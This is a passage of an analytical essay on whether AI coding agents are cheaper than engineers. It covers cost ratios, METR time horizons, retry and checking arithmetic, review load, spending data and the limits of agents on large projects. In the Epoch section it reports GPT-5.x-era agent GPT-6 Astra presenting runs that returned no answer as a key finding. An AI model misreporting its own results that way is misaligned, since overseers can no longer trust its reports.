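The reply's author made that comparison using METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the author selected successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon, or about 95 to 155 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon. The author then estimated the price of the tokens in each run and divided it by METR's recorded human cost for the task.

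The leading models' median cost ratio was about 3%, and it did not trend upward across successive models, even though their horizons had grown from minutes to hours. The result changed little when the author widened or narrowed the range of task lengths. Ratios were also well below one at the 80% horizon, where models solve 80% of tasks, though o1 and its preview version were notably more expensive.

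Expensive successes on very long tasks might still have driven the growth in horizons, so the author looked at how the cost ratio changed with task length among successful runs. The ratio fell as tasks got longer. This doesn't mean that models become more efficient on longer tasks, because they solve far fewer of them, and the ones they do solve are probably those that happen to be cheap for them. But only successes can lengthen a horizon, and these successes weren't expensive for their length.

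### How fast do horizons grow on a small budget?

The reply's author also calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within a given share of human pay. For a task of length *t*, the chance is

$$P(t) = P_{\text{solve}}(t) \times P_{\text{afford}}(t)$$

where the last term is the chance that a successful run stays within the limit. If a model solves 60% of two-hour tasks, and 90% of those successes are cheap enough, it completes 54% of them affordably. Two hours is then within its affordable horizon. The author fitted the two chances separately because they move in opposite directions, with longer tasks harder to solve but successes on them more likely to be within the limit.

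The strictest limit was one thirty-second of human pay, or $30 for an eight-hour task at $120 an hour. Even under that limit, the affordable horizon doubled about every three months from 2024 onwards. With or without a limit, doubling times ranged from 3.0 to 3.3 months, and from 2.8 to 3.1 months at 80% reliability.

A cost limit shortens the horizon, even if it hardly changes the rate of growth. One thirty-second is about 3%, the same as the median cost ratio, so near a leading model's horizon the limit rules out about half of its successes. A model that solves half of these tasks would complete only a quarter of them within the limit, so its horizon within the limit must be shorter. If the limit cut the horizon in half, a company on that budget would be about three months behind one that ignored cost, whereas Ord had expected the gap to keep widening.

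The strictest limits also exclude some models altogether, which leaves fewer data points for estimating the trend. This matters less to a buyer, who can choose a cheaper model.

### Why GPT-5's price depends on the method

According to the reply, GPT-5's median cost for a successful run on a task of one to two hours was $1.29. Ord's method, however, requires a limit of more than $10 per task to give GPT-5 a horizon in that range. The difference comes from the expenses the limit has to cover.

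METR fits a curve in which results on long tasks also affect the estimates for shorter ones. A limit of a few dollars covers nearly all of GPT-5's successes on two-hour tasks, but it turns the model's more expensive successes on much longer tasks into failures, which shifts the curve and lowers the horizon.

Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and spends $2 on a typical two-hour success and $16 on a typical eight-hour one. If the horizon reaches two hours only when the limit is high enough to include the eight-hour successes, Ord's method divides $16 by two hours and gives $8 an hour, even though the two-hour tasks cost $1 an hour and the eight-hour tasks cost $2 an hour.

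Something similar happened with GPT-5. On METR's updated data, its horizon is about two hours with a $10 spending limit and about three and a half hours with no limit. The increase comes mainly from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. The author sums up the problem as dividing the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon.

The author also applied a version of Ord's method to the newer data, using the spending needed to reach 95% of each model's full horizon. The resulting costs were $5 to $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. Because the method overstates costs by such different amounts for different models, a rising trend in Ord's measure might come from the method alone.

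Even $59 an hour is about half the human rate in Ord's chart. Much of his most striking result, that GPT-5 cost as much as an engineer, therefore seems to come from the estimated OpenAI prices rather than from his method of calculating hourly cost.

The reply is right that Ord's figure isn't the price of any particular piece of work. A company that wants a two-hour task done doesn't have to pay for attempts at eight-hour ones. But the figure is relevant to METR's trend, because GPT-5's full horizon depends on long runs that cost well over $10 each. A company that refused to pay for them would have a less capable model than the headline number suggests.

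Ord commented on a draft of the reply but does not seem to have published an answer to it.

### How far can the 3% figure be trusted?

The main 3% figure excludes money spent on failed runs. When the author included failures, the median ratios rose for o1, its preview version and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, and hardly changed for most other models. That is reassuring about the trend, but a median can miss the effect of a few very expensive runs, which a company would still have to pay for. The author also found that the mean cost of successful runs was still much lower than Ord's figures.

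Selection is harder to correct for. If a model succeeds mostly on tasks that are easy for it, the runs behind the 3% are unusually cheap, and the tasks it fails might have cost far more to solve. The author acknowledges this and relies more on the trend than on the level. The results at the 80% horizon reduce this concern, because when a model solves most tasks, its successes are less likely to be only the cheap ones.

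The cost of each run is an estimate. For most models, METR's data give only the total number of tokens in a run, so the author multiplied this by the average of the prices for reading and writing, as if agents did equal amounts of each. Agents usually read far more than they write. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the author averaged $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written to get $18. If nine tokens in ten were read, the average would be $8.40, even without the discount for cached text. Anthropic charged half as much per token as the reseller whose prices the author used.

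Both assumptions make models look more expensive than they were. Models would instead look cheaper than they were if METR's totals left out some of the text that agents reread, but the author checked the estimates against a few runs with known costs and found them reasonable.

Each median is also based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about five would fall in the range that the reply used for a model with a two-hour horizon. Running a model several times on each task would not make the tasks more varied. The reply used a larger suite, though, and its results across many models are more convincing than the median for any one of them.

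The estimate of the human's cost is as doubtful as the estimate of the model's. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If a company's alternative is an engineer who already knows the program, and that engineer is faster by the same factor, a cost ratio of 3% becomes 15% to 54%. The model would still be cheaper, but on some projects the saving might no longer justify checking its work.

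Finally, a trend that is flat for tasks lasting minutes or hours may not stay flat for tasks lasting months. Rereading a growing history would roughly double an agent's hourly cost each time the number of steps doubled, though compaction prevents most of that increase. Loosely specified work may also raise costs, because an agent that has to find out what the customer wants can spend a lot building things nobody will use. Most tasks in METR's records, by contrast, are clearly specified.

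### Room to spend more

If a model costs 3% of an engineer's pay, a company could increase its spending on each task about 33-fold before the model cost as much as the engineer. The reply's author therefore expects extra inference compute to add to METR's trend instead of making it unaffordable.

The size of this benefit depends on where a model is on its curve. At Ord's saturation point, where the slope is one tenth, spending 33 times as much would make the horizon only about 40% longer. Where the slope is one third, the same increase would make the horizon about three times as long. The reply's author expects models to get better at using extra computation, and UK AISI has found that newer models gain more from it.

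Some evidence also suggests that higher spending isn't the only reason newer models can complete longer tasks. McFadyen and colleagues, whom METR cites, found that newer models had improved mainly because they completed more tasks, and more reliably, and less because they used computation more efficiently. That fits the reply's account, in which costs rise because the models take on more work. It gives less support to the idea that a new model will do the same work as an older one with far fewer tokens.

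### Choosing the right measure

METR's review treats the different measures of cost and ability as answers to different questions. Specifying which question each number answers resolves much of the dispute between Ord and the reply.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| METR's headline horizon | How long a task can the model do half the time when money hardly matters? |
| Ord's hourly cost at the cheapest point | What is the least a buyer must allow per task, for each hour of horizon gained? |
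| Ord's hourly cost at the saturation point | What must a buyer allow per task to get nearly the full headline horizon? |
| The reply's cost ratio | When the model solves a task near its horizon, what share of a human's pay does it use? |
| The reply's affordable horizon | How long a task can the model do half the time for a fixed share of human pay? |

The cost ratio comes closest to what a manager needs when deciding whether to give a model a particular task. The affordable horizon is better for forecasting when models will be able to do longer work cheaply. Here the reply's evidence is clearly stronger than Ord's, because it covers more models and newer ones, and uses actual runs instead of points read off a chart with estimated prices. Ord's question is still a good one, since METR's headline horizon leaves out cost.

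All of these comparisons use wages to measure what a task is worth. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a commenter noted that, at a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. The commenter found this implausible and asked whether any evidence showed how a model's value changes with its ability. A company might pay more than an engineer's wage for a model that finishes a project months earlier, or that does work for which it can't find an engineer. It might also pay far less than that wage for a program it would never have hired anyone to write.

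The comparison may also change when agents keep improving as they spend more. METR (2026), proposing a new measure, explains that the exact budget matters little if an agent stops improving well below human cost, but becomes important if the agent is still improving as its cost approaches a person's. METR tested this with agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem people had already worked hard on. The best agents found real improvements, but people were better value for budgets above a threshold of at most about $3,000.

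## What do failed attempts, checking and falling prices do to the comparison?

The 3% cost ratio comes from runs that succeeded. A company also pays for the runs that fail, and for the time engineers spend finding out which ones did. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and it succeeds with probability *p*, the company needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so each success costs

$$\frac{a+v}{p}$$

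Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of completing a task, each attempt costs $30, and an engineer paid $120 an hour needs half an hour to check each result. Each success then costs $360 on average, and $240 of that is for checking. The agent is cheaper than the engineer only if the task would take the engineer more than three hours.

### How long a task is worth retrying?

Longer tasks fail more often, so each success takes more attempts. With a constant half-life *h*, as in Ord's model, an agent needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average to complete a task of length *t*. If each attempt costs a fraction *r* of what a human would earn for the task, and checking is free, retrying from scratch is cheaper than hiring the human only while

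$$r \cdot 2^{t/h} < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad t < h \log_2\frac{1}{r}$$

At a cost ratio of 3%, the limit is about five half-lives. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours, roughly what METR now finds for the best models, could compete on tasks of up to five working weeks. At that length, it would succeed only once in 33 attempts. A tenfold price cut adds 3.3 half-lives and raises the limit to a little over eight weeks. Doubling the half-life instead raises it to ten weeks, the same as a 33-fold price cut.

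Margot Stakenborg's *Agent Economics* (2026) builds a model around this calculation. She assumed a half-life of 5 hours, 80 agent steps for each hour of human work, $0.22 a step and an engineer at $150 an hour, plus small added costs for growing context and oversight. In her model, the agent cost half as much as the engineer on an eight-hour task and 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour one. On a 40-hour task, it needed 256 attempts and cost about $243,000, compared with $6,000 for the engineer.

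Stakenborg concluded that the half-life matters far more than the price. This is right for tasks several half-lives long, but price matters more for short tasks, which agents usually complete at the first or second attempt. On an eight-hour task, lengthening the half-life from one hour to five reduces the expected number of attempts from 256 to three, which saves the same amount as an 84-fold price cut. Lengthening it again, from five hours to 25, only reduces the attempts from three to 1.25, so a tenfold price cut would then save much more.

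She lists several reasons why her model may be too pessimistic. For example, an engineer can often finish a failed attempt in less time than it would take to start over, and tests can catch mistakes along the way.

### Checking costs more than computing

Ord commented that the model was a good explanation of why trying many times doesn't make tasks far beyond an AI's horizon affordable, and why falling prices alone won't change that. He also told Stakenborg about Hamilton's curve, on which long tasks succeed more often than a constant half-life predicts. He wrote that this would make many retries more tenable, and that the limit might then be the cost of human checking.

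Stakenborg's updated version uses Hamilton's curve with *k* at 0.7. It also includes the cost of checking every attempt, with each check set at 20% of the time the task would take a human. The first version counted oversight roughly once per task, regardless of the number of attempts. The table gives the agent's cost as a multiple of the engineer's, still with a five-hour horizon.

| Task length | First version | Updated, free checking | Updated, with checking |
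|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 40 hours | 41 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 80 hours | about 10,000 | 15 | 40 |

For each hour of human work, an attempt costs $17.60 in computation and $30 in checking, so checking accounts for 63% of the bill.

The five-hour horizon is out of date. Stakenborg expected models to reach 40 hours in November 2027, about a year later than they did. In her model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon needs 3.1 attempts at a two-week task. Together, these attempts cost about $4,300 for computation and $7,400 for checking. An engineer would cost $12,000, so the agent barely saves anything. If checking were free, the agent would cost about a third as much as the engineer.

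With the simpler constant half-life, if checking one attempt costs a fraction *c* of the human's pay for the task, the limit becomes *h* log₂(1/(*r* + *c*)). A price cut therefore raises the limit less than it would if checking were free.

| Checking, as a share of human pay | Limit at *r* = 3% | Limit after a tenfold price cut | Limit if the model were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 half-lives | 8.4 | none |
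| 10% | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If checking each attempt takes an engineer a fifth of the time the task would take by hand, using even a free model costs more than doing the work by hand on tasks much longer than two half-lives. Good automatic tests help more than a cheaper model because engineers only need to check the attempts that pass. If an agent succeeds a quarter of the time and the tests reject 90% of its failures, engineers check 1.3 attempts per success instead of four.

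### Tasks that more attempts won't solve

All of these calculations assume that the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. But of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never.

Suppose a company has 300 such tasks: 100 that the model always solves, 100 that it solves half the time and 100 that it never solves. The first round of 300 attempts solves 150 tasks, or one for every two attempts. The second round tries the remaining 150 and solves only 25, or one for every six attempts. In the next three rounds, each success takes about 10, 18 and 34 attempts. If an attempt costs 3% of what an engineer would be paid for the task, each success in the fifth round costs slightly more than the engineer would. If checking each attempt adds another 20% of the engineer's pay, a success costs 38% more than the engineer by the second round.

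The company would do best to let the agent try each task once and give the failures to an engineer. The 300 attempts, including checking, would cost 23% of what engineers would charge for all the tasks, and having engineers do the 150 failed tasks would cost another 50%. The company would therefore save 27%, even though the agent fails half the time. The saving would be larger if someone could tell in advance which tasks the model never solves.

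Hamilton's curve may make retries look better than they are, because the long tasks a model completes may be the easy ones. If so, another attempt at a hard task would be unlikely to help.

### Paying for one stage at a time

Checkpoints change the arithmetic because a failure costs only the stage in which it happens. If a project of length *t* has stages of length *s*, and someone checks each stage before the next begins, the whole project costs

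$$(r+c)\,2^{s/h}$$

as a fraction of the human's pay. The project's length has dropped out of the formula. A project twice as long costs twice as much, just as it would with an engineer, whereas starting from scratch after every failure makes the cost grow exponentially.

This example assumes a 400-hour project, an agent with a half-life of 40 hours, a cost ratio of 3% and checking at 20%. The last column adds two hours of an engineer's time per stage for writing instructions and fitting the result into the rest of the program.

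| Length of each stage | Attempts per stage | Cost, compared with an engineer | With two extra hours per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hours (no checkpoints) | 1,024 | 236 times | 236 times |
| 40 hours | 2.0 | 46% | 51% |
| 20 hours | 1.4 | 33% | 43% |
| 8 hours | 1.15 | 26% | 51% |

Shorter stages waste less work, but the overhead eventually outweighs the saving. In this example, stages of about 20 hours are cheapest. Stakenborg found a similar balance in her first model, where dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight parts cut its cost from 4.3 times the engineer's cost to between one and two times.

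She also notes that some work, such as decisions about a program's architecture, doesn't divide cleanly, and that an agent working on part seven may not have the reasoning of the agent that worked on part one. The arithmetic also depends on accurate checks. If the reminder table in the to-do application passes its check while storing the wrong kind of time, the company pays for every later stage built on it, then pays again to redo those stages.

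### When do people become better value?

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. This measure doesn't require judging each task as a success or a failure.

METR measured the effort behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind the other records. It concluded that each further 1% reduction in time took about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

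METR then ran six agents, each based on a different model, with budgets of around $10,000. They started from a record set in March 2026. Training times vary by chance, so METR retested the agents' claimed improvements many times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and about $3,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, equal to one or two typical human contributions.

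If an agent beats a human at $1,000, running it again doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run has few left to find. In this experiment, the agents mostly adjusted settings. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to accept, but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

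Cheaper tokens would not have changed the result much, because experiments on rented chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments made up 80% of the cost, a tenfold cut in token prices would lower the total bill by only 18%. METR thinks its scaffold wasted a good deal on experiments, but doubts that fixing this would greatly change the horizons.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because it couldn't count all the hours contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. It also warns that agents had already contributed to the starting record, which left less to find, and that developers may have trained their models on this contest.

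The measure also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone. METR suggests that a sensible buyer would use the agent until another dollar would buy more progress from a person, then switch. That point comes before the expenditure horizon, because the horizon averages in the agent's cheap early gains.

A software company could apply the same reasoning to making a program faster, since speed is easy to measure. The reasoning would be harder to apply to designing a new product, because nobody can say what a 1% improvement is.

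### Thirteen times cheaper each year

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's finding that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

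The cost of matching a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Costs also fall faster in mathematics than in games.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices at a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. In another study it cites, the expected cost of a correct answer (the cost per success without human checking) fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

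Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which resembles a software project lasting weeks. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the price decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors are subsidizing prices, some of the savings could disappear.

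We also can't infer what a new ability will cost from the falling price of reaching a fixed score. METR notes that the cost of reaching a score is finite only if the model can reach it at all. If no model can complete a certain two-year project, doing it with a model has no finite cost that could fall.

For an agent with a 40-hour half-life, a 3% cost ratio and free checking, a 13-fold price cut would extend the break-even length from about five weeks to nearly nine. If checking cost 20% of human pay, the same price cut would add only about a day. If the half-life grew tenfold in a year, about the recent pace of METR's time horizons, and the cost ratio stayed the same, the break-even length would grow tenfold in both cases. Price cuts therefore matter most for work that models can already do, while longer projects depend much more on reliability and cheaper checking.

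### Reviewers can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of what happens to checking when a company greatly increases its use of AI. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the program, normally after colleagues review them.

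Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company had also hired more people, so the total more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

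The company didn't undo changes more often, and developers were no more likely than usual to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. A planning mistake may also take months to show up. The increase in output was concentrated in newer parts of the company's code, while a long project's code is old for much of its life. In repositories created before 2022, AI's estimated effect was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 44% in newer ones.

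AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay may have come from busy reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that did find 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. The paper's own survey of 239 practitioners suggests that review effort depends on how the change is submitted. Reviewers were willing to examine AI-written code if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and test results, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain it. Otherwise, the reviewer has to do that work.

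The pattern is less consistent in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower in early 2024, at around 50%, so their use of agents explains only part of the difference.

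Less review makes each attempt cheaper but the success rate harder to know. Skipping a check that costs 20% of an engineer's pay loses money if one in ten accepted changes is faulty and repairing it takes more than twice the original work.

### What companies spend on coding agents

Most companies still spend far less on coding agents than on engineers. The table compares several figures from 2026 with an engineer's cost of about $19,200 a month, which is 160 hours at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

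| Who is spending | Monthly spending per person | Share of an engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies, on Claude Code | about $270 per programmer | 1.4% |
| He and colleagues' company, on Claude Code | $856 per developer | 4.5% |
| Top 1% of companies, on all AI | $7,500 per employee | 39% |
| Median company, on all AI | $11.38 per employee | 0.06% |

The first row is based on an assumed 21 working days at $13 a day. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that average, up from $6 some months earlier. The last two rows are for customers of Ramp, a business payments company, as described in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026). Those rows cover every employee, many of whom write no code, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two.

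Some teams spend much more. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, Landymore (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. His team works on deep learning, so this probably includes training and experiments as well as coding agents. Landymore also reports that some individual users had monthly token bills above $150,000 and that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April.

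Bills can rise while prices fall because developers use more tokens and choose stronger models. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to an average of about $19 across all pull requests. If AI caused the whole increase in output, each additional pull request cost about $37 in tokens. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that April's output was only 46% higher than it would have been without AI, in which case each additional pull request cost about $61.

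Both figures are small compared with the roughly $900 in engineer pay that went into each pull request before the change. But neither includes spending on Cursor, the company's other coding tool, or the reviewer's time, which would add $30 for fifteen minutes at $120 an hour. Nobody measured whether the additional pull requests were worth as much as the earlier ones.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that token costs for AI coding will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Spending would have to grow enormously from $270 a month, though spending at He and colleagues' company grew twentyfold in nine months. The forecast could come true without agents being more expensive than people for the same work. For example, a company might spend as much on tokens as on salaries because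 each developer now finishes three times as much work.

Many companies can't yet tell whether they are in that position. *Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone* (Hale, 2026) reports that they often don't know what AI coding costs them. Some respond by limiting use, which Newsroom America's summary criticises because limits restrict valuable work along with waste. It recommends dividing the total cost of AI-assisted development by the number of changes that pass review and reach the program, while tracking defects and rework. This is close to the cost per success if passing review is good evidence that a change works, but at He and colleagues' company, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment.

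## What do projects of many person-years need beyond more compute, and when might they come?

Dividing the bill by the number of accepted changes treats a project as a collection of separate pieces of work. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, another essay on Second Thoughts, published in late 2025, Steve Newman argues that this is a mistake for large projects.

An engineer who builds one part of a program learns things that can help with the rest. They may find a testing trick that works elsewhere, notice something odd about the data, or form a small doubt about the design that, together with many others, eventually makes them rethink it. In the to-do application, whoever works out why the reminders go wrong in October will also know to check every other feature that uses dates. If a separate agent does the repair and the scaffold then discards its history, the project keeps the new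 table but loses what the agent learned. The agent could write a report, but it would have to guess which of its observations will matter to someone else.

### Writely and Scalyr

Newman, Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter built the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year. Some of the work was hard, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it. But all three could keep the whole system in mind, and they fixed problems as they came up without worrying about long-term effects.

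Newman founded Scalyr in 2011, and a team that grew to dozens of engineers worked on it for ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. It analysed huge quantities of log data, the records that programs write as they run, which required thousands of servers. Fixing faults one by one would have overwhelmed the team, so engineers had to review a month of incidents to find a single change that would prevent a class of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding to build on its speed and low cost, which had been a minor detail of the original product. The team then spent years changing parts of the servers in manageable steps, testing its critical assumptions early.

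Newman thinks the skills that built Writely would have been far from sufficient to build Scalyr, and often counterproductive. He also thinks current models are poor at picking out the important details in a mass of information, learning on the job, and noticing which of their own methods work. Running a model for longer does not give it these skills, though notes and a longer context may partly make up for its weakness at learning on the job.

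This is one engineer's recollection of two projects that differed in more than size. Scalyr also had to find customers, and a company could leave that problem to its managers while agents did most of the engineering. The monthly incidents are better evidence for Newman's case, because engineers can't keep such a system running unless they know the particular ways it fails.

### Are large projects made of small ones?

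Newman quotes the opposing view from an unpublished forecast he had been asked to review. According to the draft, a model that can divide up a task, make plans and correct its mistakes will handle longer tasks by "applying the same skills over and over". Going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks would then be much easier than going from one hour to two, and a model that could manage a month-long project might manage one of any length.

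Cotra makes a more concrete argument for a similar conclusion. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day to build is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting each other. A written design and a list of separate jobs start to help when the work takes a month, and people nearly always divide a project of several years among a team. Most large projects may therefore consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size going, with manager agents spending their week deciding what the others should do.

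Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project into tasks precise enough for people who don't understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than human teams do, so she thinks it may work for a surprisingly large class of software. A colleague of hers at METR has suggested that the calendar time a large team needs may measure difficulty better than the time one person would need. Scalyr took 100 times as much labour as Writely, but only 30 times as much calendar time.

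A commenter on Newman's essay thought that AI research sets a lower bar than software engineering as a whole. In their experience, the average language-model research project lasts three or four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. They expected AI to be able, by 2028, to automate projects that now take two or three researchers three to six months. Such projects take 0.5 to 1.5 person-years of work, about as much as Writely.

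If longer tasks only required more of the same skills, the doubling time of time horizons should shorten as horizons get longer. In early 2026, when the best models had horizons of a few hours, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months. Now that horizons are around a working week, the reported figure is 3.6 months, so growth has neither sped up nor stalled. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, so they hardly test what Newman had to learn at Scalyr.

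### Epoch tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' work, which is less tidy. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first trial with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch held the results to the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. When Hong repeated the trial in November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard.

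GPT-6 Astra made a mistake similar to the wrong reminder table. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A larger budget for GPT-6 Astra itself might only have produced more runs with the same fault.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. The 65% may therefore come largely from the easier requirements. But Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, so the score leaves out some work models can already do.

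Epoch found a wider gap when it asked agents to complete a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even though agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. This first version of the test used only one paper, so other projects might give quite different results.

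### What happens to code that agents keep extending

If Newman is right, an agent that works through a program one task at a time should make choices that suit the current task but cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 programs that agents built in three to eight stages each, 196 in all.

One of the programs searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally another three languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth.

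Agents always build on their own earlier code. They receive a description of what the program should do but never see the tests. Each stage begins without the previous conversation, so an agent has to work out its earlier decisions from the files.

GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole program. The lack of complete programs is weak evidence that the code decayed, because GPT-5.5 got all the new behaviour right at only 28.1% of the stages. At that rate, if the stages were independent, it would get five in a row right about once in 570 attempts, even if its code never got worse.

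The difference between 28.1% and 14.8% is better evidence. At nearly half of the stages where the new feature fully worked, the program still failed a test from an earlier stage, either because the agent had just broken something or because it had not fixed an old mistake.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions:

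$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{C_f>10} C_f\sqrt{L_f}}{\sum_{f} C_f\sqrt{L_f}}$$

Here $C_f$ is the number of independent paths through a function *f*, and $L_f$ is its line count. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines counts for 200, as much as ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each combined. A program containing only those eleven functions would have 50% erosion.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 68%. In 473 Python projects from public repositories, it rose in 53% and averaged 34%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven settings, where a programmer would normally write one short function and call it seven times.

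Better instructions made the code tidier but not more correct. When the researchers listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the average for the public projects. But its code still got worse from stage to stage, and it passed every test at only 9.2% of the stages. When it had to write a plan before coding, it passed every test at 8.2%. Some of this drop may be luck, because the researchers used each model's best run as the baseline. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a written plan is enough to protect a program from its early design choices.

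SlopCodeBench tests a problem of large projects on a small scale, with GPT-5.5 spending about six minutes on each stage. The standard instructions didn't ask agents to stop and reorganise the code, as a team might. No human programmers attempted the same 36 programs, and stronger models have appeared since. The tidier programs didn't pass more tests, so the experiment doesn't show that erosion causes failures within a few stages. Even so, it supports Newman's argument better than most benchmarks could, because the agents had to build on their own early decisions.

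### How much steering do people still do?

AI companies' own figures suggest that agents seldom work on large programs without human help. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

This figure measures how often people help but not how much time they spend. In a project with 500 changes, people would have to help with 440. At 15 minutes each, that would be 110 hours, which is very little for a project of several person-years. A company could therefore save a great deal of labour long before its agents could finish such a project alone. But those 110 hours may be the hardest to replace if they include the few decisions that the rest of the project depends on.

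OpenAI's agents did best at checking training runs, a narrow, well-defined job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they also completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If the two to four hours are human working time, the agents' 50% horizon is about three hours on OpenAI's research tasks, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

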